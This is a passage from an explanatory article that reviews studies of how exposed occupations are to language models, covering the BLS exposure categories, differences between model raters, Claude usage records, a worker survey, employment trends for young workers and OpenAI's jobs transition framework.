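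The regression suggests that, between two jobs with equal amounts of reading, writing and programming, raters saw less for a model to do in the more scientific one. It doesn't show that scientific occupations have low exposure. Laboratory work and fieldwork could explain some of the difference, as could raters' doubts about the reasoning of 2023 models. The regression cannot separate these explanations.

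Rock considers the high exposure of researchers important to the argument that language models are a general-purpose technology. If the models make discovery easier, the effects could spread to every industry that uses the discoveries. These effects would be larger than the time saved in research jobs, but they depend on whether doing individual tasks faster leads to more discoveries, which the ratings do not measure.

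### Industries and Baumol's cost disease

Eloundou and colleagues also averaged β across each industry's occupations, weighted by employment. Data processing, information processing and hospitals score high in both the human and the GPT-4 ratings, while manufacturing, agriculture and mining score lower. Much hospital work is physical, but hospitals also employ many people who keep records, handle bills and write up cases.

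Legal services rank first on Felten and colleagues' ability scores, followed by securities and insurance. Hospitals are not in their top 20. In both rankings, industries whose staff work mainly with information tend to rank higher.

Eloundou and colleagues compared GPT-4's industry scores with growth in labour productivity and total factor productivity since 2012, and found little relationship with either. The comparison matters because of Baumol's cost disease, the economist William Baumol's explanation for why services such as health care and education keep getting more expensive. When factories produce more per hour and raise wages, hospitals have to raise pay as well to keep their staff, even if a nurse can care for no more patients than before. The cost of care then rises relative to the cost of manufactured goods.

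Suppose language models mostly sped up industries whose productivity was already growing fast, and people did not buy much more from those industries as prices fell. Those industries would then shrink as a share of the economy, and services with slow productivity growth would take up even more of it. Eloundou and colleagues see little sign of this in the exposure scores, and they call that a potentially optimistic result.

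The optimism is reasonable but limited. The lack of a correlation means that exposure is not concentrated in the industries that grew fastest, but the slower ones may still not catch up. Hospitals would have to use language models to provide more care per worker, and rules on patient safety or privacy could make that take longer than it would in a software company.

### The Bureau of Labor Statistics categories

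The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories*, published on 27 August 2026, divide 831 occupations into low, moderate, high and very high exposure. "GPTs are GPTs" is one of their five sources. The Bureau had used the paper's scores before. According to its poster *Projecting AI Impacts on Employment*, staff first chose occupations for closer study using scores that Felten and colleagues published in 2021, and later updated these with scores from the *Science* version of the paper.

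For the new categories, the Bureau converted every source into percentile ranks, so that each occupation's score shows only its position relative to others. It took the median rank of the six measures in "GPTs are GPTs" (α, β and ζ from people and from GPT-4). It then combined the sources in two groups:

- Three sources rate what AI could do: "GPTs are GPTs", Felten and colleagues' 2021 scores, and a set of ratings by Eisfeldt, Schubert, Taska and Zhang. The Bureau took the median of their ranks.
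- Two sources use records of conversations with AI, from Anthropic's Claude and Microsoft's Copilot. The Bureau took the median of these ranks too.

A clustering algorithm then grouped occupations that were similar on both medians.

"GPTs are GPTs" influences the result more than you would expect from one of five sources. Eisfeldt and colleagues applied its framework with a different model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. An occupation's theoretical rank is the median of three numbers, two of which come from these related studies, so it can never fall outside the range those two set. Anthropic's measure also relies on the task ratings from "GPTs are GPTs". Agreement between the categories and that paper's ranking is therefore only weak confirmation of the ranking.

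TechInformed counts 206 occupations in the very high exposure category, about a quarter of the total, including web developers and customer service representatives. Web developers fit the pattern of high exposure among computer workers whose jobs require extensive preparation. Customer service representatives are in Job Zone 2, where the average β is only 0.16, so a zone with a low average can still include highly exposed office jobs. The Bureau expects employment of customer service representatives to fall by 5% by 2035 and employment of web developers to grow by nearly 4%. It warns that the exposure categories are not employment forecasts.

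The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections* reports AI-related changes mostly in computer and mathematical work, arts and media, business administration and legal services. Scientists are not among these groups, despite their high exposure in the *Science* version. The Bureau adjusts a projection only when it finds convincing evidence of a change, which a high exposure score alone does not provide.

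The categories also depend only on percentile ranks, so they would stay the same if a new model raised every occupation's exposure without changing the order. The Bureau notes that its three theoretical sources assume AI capabilities from mid-2023 or earlier.

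## How the estimates compare with new ratings, actual AI use and employment

### The same rubric with other models

Yin, Vu and Persico (2026), in *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 rate identical task descriptions using the 2023 rubric. Average exposure ranged from 0.14 to 0.51 depending on the model, a 3.6-fold difference. Any two of the models gave the same label to between 57% and 73% of tasks, similar to the 65.6% agreement on β between people and GPT-4 in 2023.

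Lund and colleagues report that ratings differed most for supervisory jobs and jobs that mix cognitive and physical tasks, while ratings of purely physical or purely linguistic work were stable. The Financial Times' *Who decides which jobs AI will take?* reports that Claude rated many jobs that involve managing people, from chief executives to factory-floor supervisors, as highly exposed, while Gemini gave them very low scores. The models' ratings also differed for accountants and advertising managers, according to *Should AI Be Measuring AI?*, an article from Yin's university, Northwestern. Economists' exposure score was 10% with GPT-4, just over 50% with GPT-5 and 80% with Claude.

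GPT-5's scores were roughly twice GPT-4's on average, and Yin attributes some of that difference to newer models having information about AI's recent abilities. But Gemini 2.5 is also newer than GPT-4, and its scores were the lowest of the three, so progress in AI can't explain the whole spread. The models seem to interpret the question differently.

Published accounts differ on what the range of 14% to 51% measures. Northwestern University describes it as the share of the average job's tasks that AI could affect. IZA World of Labor's *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk* (2026), an opinion piece by Yin, describes it as the share of occupations with "high direct exposure". "Direct exposure" is the rubric's term for E1, so these scores are probably closer to α than to β. The 10% for economists suggests the same, because a desk job in which software could speed up every task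 has a β of at least 50%. If so, the models' ratings differed most on whether a task needs extra software, which is also where human and GPT-4 ratings differed in 2023.

The choice of model also affected estimates of AI's effect on employment. Yin and colleagues ran the same analysis with each model's scores, comparing how employment changed over time for more and less exposed groups. For individual workers, the size of the estimated effect varied 2.4-fold. For counties, the estimate ranged from a statistically significant negative effect to a positive effect that was not significant. In her opinion piece, Yin writes that one model predicted employment losses and another predicted gains. This slightly overstates the result, since one set of scores shows a loss and another shows no clear effect.

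None of this directly undermines the 19% figure, which uses human ratings. The problem is greater for later employment studies, many of which use GPT-4's ratings. Yin and colleagues recommend that these studies report results from several models. They also warn against updating the scores by having a new model apply the old rubric, because a change in the average could come from either the new rater or better AI.

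### A different rubric on which models agree

In *What Jobs Can AI Learn?*, Tomei and Klein Teeselink (2026) got much more consistent ratings with a different rubric. They asked how feasible it would be to train an AI system on each task through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and receives a reward for good results. A task that requires a physical body scores zero. The rater scores every other task from 1 to 10 on eight dimensions, such as whether a computer can check the result and whether developers can simulate the setting cheaply. The task's score is the average of the eight, rescaled to 0–100.

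| | Yin and colleagues | Tomei and Klein Teeselink |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Could a language model halve the time? | Could developers train AI to do the task? |
| Raters | GPT-5, Gemini 2.5, Claude 4.5 | Gemini 3.8 Flash, GPT-5.6 Luna, GLM-5.3 |
| Lowest and highest average | 0.14 and 0.51 | 29.0 and 33.1 out of 100 |
| Consistency across tasks | 57–73% of labels match | Correlations of 0.87–0.90 |

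At the level of occupations, the correlations between models rise to about 0.97. Language models can therefore rate thousands of tasks consistently, and the instability that Yin and colleagues found is not inevitable. But the comparison doesn't show why the second study's ratings were more consistent. That study used newer models, asked them to reason through each task in a set order, and averaged eight scores, which lets some errors cancel out. Even with all of these changes, a question about halving the time might still produce unstable answers.

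Much of the correlation between the models' task scores comes from a fairly easy distinction, whether a task is physical. Each model gave about 43% of tasks a zero for being physical, and pairs of models agreed on that decision for 94% to 95% of tasks. The decision accounts for roughly four fifths of the variance in task scores. A rough calculation from the published averages suggests that two models that agreed only on which tasks are physical, and scored the rest at random, would still have a correlation of 0.7 to 0.8. The actual correlations are higher, so the models also agree about desk work.

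The same thing happens when Tomei and Klein Teeselink compare their index with the 2023 scores. Across occupations, its correlation with GPT-4's β is 0.91. When they leave out physical tasks, it falls to 0.38, and the correlation with the human β becomes slightly negative, at −0.10. Both measures give dishwashers low scores, but they differ on a lot of office and creative work. Editors, writers and physicists have many tasks that a language model could speed up but whose results are hard to check automatically. Power plant operators have little text to write but get clear, immediate feedback. These differences don't prove the 2023 scores wrong, because a tool can save a physicist time even if no one can train it to do the physics alone.

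### Records of what people use Claude for

Records of AI use test the estimates more directly than agreement between raters, which shows only that a measure is consistent. In March 2026, Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory of Anthropic published a comparison of Claude use with the 2023 task scores. The first column of figures below comes from GPT-4's labels in the 2023 study, and the 29% is the remainder after subtracting Anthropic's two published shares from 100%.

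| 2023 score of the task | Share of O\*NET tasks | Share of Claude use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (model alone) | 14% | 68% |
| 0.5 (needs added software) | about 42% | 29% |
| 0 (not exposed) | 44% | 3% |

This is good evidence that the 2023 labels identified the kinds of task people would use a language model for. Per task on the list, Claude use is about seven times as high for tasks scored 1 as for tasks scored 0.5. Some of that gap is expected, because Claude's records don't cover specialist products built on other companies' models. People also use Claude heavily for programming, so a small number of coding tasks may account for much of the 68%.

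A high exposure score is a much poorer guide to whether anyone uses AI for a particular task. The 2023 labels rate authorising drug refills and passing prescription information to pharmacies as fully exposed, but Anthropic had not observed Claude doing this. Language models could in theory speed up 94% of tasks in computer and mathematical occupations, but observed use of Claude covered 33%.

The 33% comes from Anthropic's measure of "observed exposure", which the company built partly from the 2023 scores. As Mouchel and colleagues set out, a task counts only if it meets two conditions:

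- Anthropic has recorded at least 100 work-related uses of Claude for it.
- Its 2023 score is at least 0.5.

A task that passes gets a value between 0.5 and 1, depending on how much people let Claude do the work rather than assist with it. Anthropic then averages these values for each occupation, weighting each task by the estimated time workers spend on it.

Because of the second condition, observed exposure can't reveal tasks that the 2023 study wrongly ruled out, though it can reveal tasks that the study rated highly but nobody does with Claude. Mouchel and colleagues therefore say the two measures are not independent. The 68%, 29% and 3% split does not have this problem, because it includes use on tasks with a score of zero.

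### A survey of workers

Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) provide a more independent test in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, because they asked workers directly. In four waves of a nationally representative online survey, from August 2025 to May 2026, they identified each respondent's occupation and showed them its ten most important work activities according to O\*NET. Respondents picked the activities they regularly performed, then the ones they used generative AI for. An activity's adoption rate is the share of people doing it who use AI for it.

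They then compared adoption with four sets of exposure scores, including those from "GPTs are GPTs". Across the four sets, the scores predict between 5% and 53% of the variation in adoption across occupations, and between 7% and 44% across tasks. Two of the sets date from before 2021, so the lowest figures may not apply to the 2023 scores.

Clerical and administrative workers use AI less than their exposure would predict. Bick and colleagues suggest that modest technology skills, compliance rules and data privacy may be why. Workers in jobs with a lot of autonomy tend to use AI more than predicted, perhaps because they face fewer barriers and gain more from producing more. Raters who read only a description of a task are unlikely to notice these factors.

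Exposure scores also can't explain the large differences in AI use between people in the same job. In most occupations and tasks where people use AI, fewer than half of workers do so.

The survey also raises doubts about conversation records as a measure of jobs. Bick and colleagues compared their results with records from Claude, ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot, and no two of the four sources had a correlation above 0.4. The software that sorts conversations into tasks usually doesn't know the user's occupation, so it tends to choose generic labels. It classified more than 15% of ChatGPT conversations as editing written material, although only 2.4% of workers are in occupations for which O\*NET lists that task. A lawyer polishing a contract may be counted as an editor. This could distort Anthropic's figures for particular occupations, but it seems less likely to overturn the broad split in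 Claude use, since editing and drafting a contract are both language tasks. Northwestern University reports that employment estimates in a companion paper by Yin and Burhan Ogut shifted by 42% to 93% depending on which AI platform was behind the exposure measure.

### Employment since ChatGPT

Economists often use the scores to look for early effects of AI on jobs, although Rock has said that they were not designed to predict employment. The best-known example, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), uses payroll records from ADP, a company that processes pay for other firms. The August 2026 edition covers between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month at firms that stayed in the data from January 2021 to June 2026. It sorts occupations into fifths by GPT-4's β ratings from the 2023 study.

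Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations is 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other occupations (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). The gap was 15% in data up to July 2025. It comes mainly from firms hiring fewer young people rather than from more of them leaving, and experienced workers show no comparable gap.

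Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no sign of widespread job losses across the economy. Employment at all ages grew by about 4% in the most exposed fifth, compared with 6% in the whole sample. Massenkoff and McCrory, using observed exposure and a government survey, also found no clear rise in unemployment among the most exposed workers. But people aged 22 to 25 started jobs in exposed occupations at a rate 14% lower than in 2022, a drop that was only just statistically significant.

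Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive and list several reasons for caution about attributing them to AI. Some of the differences between more and less exposed occupations began before ChatGPT, particularly around the pandemic. The gap shrinks when they control for the education that occupations require. It is also larger in the ADP data than in national surveys, and the ADP data over-represent big firms and exposed occupations.

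They also give reasons to take AI seriously as an explanation. The gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and it remains when they exclude technology firms and computer occupations or control for remote work, although the Financial Times mentions another paper that finds remote work may explain the drop in entry-level hiring better than AI does. The declines are also concentrated in occupations where people use Claude to automate tasks rather than to help with them, a pattern that interest rates and remote work wouldn't obviously produce.

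The choice of rater matters less here than in the county estimates because the fifths, like the Bureau of Labor Statistics categories, depend only on the order of occupations. A different model would change them only if it ranked some jobs, such as accountants or managers, differently. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that the pattern holds with other exposure measures, which is some evidence that it does not depend on GPT-4's ratings alone.

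### Whether the scores measure AI or cognitive work

Several exposure measures could agree because they share a flaw. Rai (2026), in *Do AI Occupational-Exposure Scores Measure AI?*, argues that both GPT-4's 2023 scores and Felten and colleagues' 2021 scores largely measure cognitive work under another name. Across 773 occupations, GPT-4's scores correlate at 0.70 with an index of cognitive ability and at −0.83 with one of manual ability. The two sets of exposure scores correlate at 0.86 with each other.

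If exposure mostly measures whether a job is desk work, anything that affects desk jobs will look like an effect of AI. Higher interest rates or a correction after pandemic over-hiring could be mistaken for one. Rai shows how this can happen with wages. More exposed occupations pay more, but the relationship reverses after controlling for cognitive content. A much-cited divergence in wages that began before ChatGPT, which some had read as foresight about AI, almost disappears with the same control.

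Rai also tested a score by the economist Michael Webb, who compared the text of AI patents with job descriptions. Webb's score is almost uncorrelated with the other two, and its wage results do not reverse. This shows that a measure of AI exposure need not track cognitive work, but it does not show that Webb's measure is better. Rai notes that nobody has tested its validity in this comparison, and patents published by 2020 may be a poor guide to chatbots.

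Rai's objection is serious for any study that simply compares exposed and unexposed jobs. But language models do cognitive work, so a good measure of exposure to them should correlate with how much cognitive work a job involves. Controlling for cognitive content may therefore remove part of AI's effect along with the effects of other factors. Brynjolfsson and colleagues make the same point about education, which could be either a rival explanation or the route by which AI affects jobs.

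The age pattern is harder to explain by desk work alone, because older workers in the same occupations show no comparable gap. But it could still have a cause other than AI, since people looking for their first job suffer most when firms stop hiring for any reason. Separating the explanations would require comparing jobs that are equally cognitive but differ in how much of the work AI can do. Exposure measures agree only weakly on non-physical tasks, which suggests that economists do not yet have a reliable way to identify such jobs.

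### The questions OpenAI added

In *The AI jobs transition framework*, which OpenAI published in April 2026, Richmond (2026) calls exposure alone "too blunt" to predict which jobs AI will disrupt soon. Richmond starts with exposure, then considers whether a person is still central to the work and how much demand would grow if AI made the service cheaper.

Court reporters show why the second question matters. They rank among the five most exposed occupations on some measures, but most jurisdictions still legally require a person to certify each transcript. The third question depends on the price elasticity of demand. If AI lets each worker produce about 10% more and prices fall by about 10%, employment holds steady only if customers buy about 10% more, an elasticity of about 1. Richmond's estimates for teachers are between 0.3 and 0.45, so cheaper teaching would not create enough demand to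 keep the same number of teachers employed. Exposure has almost no correlation with these elasticity estimates, so an occupation's exposure ranking does little to predict whether demand would grow enough to maintain employment.

OpenAI's *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026) applies the framework to 921 occupations and sorts jobs into four groups.

| Group | Share of jobs | Reasoning | Examples |
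|---|---|---|---|
| Higher automation risk | 18% | High exposure, little need for a person, too little new demand | Data-entry clerks, proofreaders |
| Likely to reorganise | 24% | High exposure, a person still needed, too little new demand | Lawyers, accountants, teachers |
| Could grow | 12% | High exposure, enough new demand | Tutors, mental-health counsellors |
| Less immediate change | 46% | No clear near-term pressure | Electricians, roofers |

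The word "reorganise" understates the risk to the second group. Richmond's report says that employment in these occupations may decline, even though some workers will still be needed. This group and the jobs at higher automation risk together make up 42% of jobs, and AI could reduce the number of workers in both. OpenAI stresses that the shares are not forecasts of job losses.

OpenAI's own data give some support to the grouping, showing about three times as much ChatGPT use in the jobs it considers most at risk as across the workforce. But since early 2024, unemployment has risen more in some less exposed occupations than in this highest-risk group.

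The additional questions are sensible, but GPT-5.4 judged both whether a job needs a person and how demand would respond. Some of the results are hard to reconcile. OpenAI gives software developers as a likely example of reorganisation, while Richmond lists them among the occupations with the most elastic demand, which would seem to put them in the group that could grow. Models gave quite different answers to the simpler question of whether AI could halve the time a task takes, so another model might well sort many of these jobs differently.
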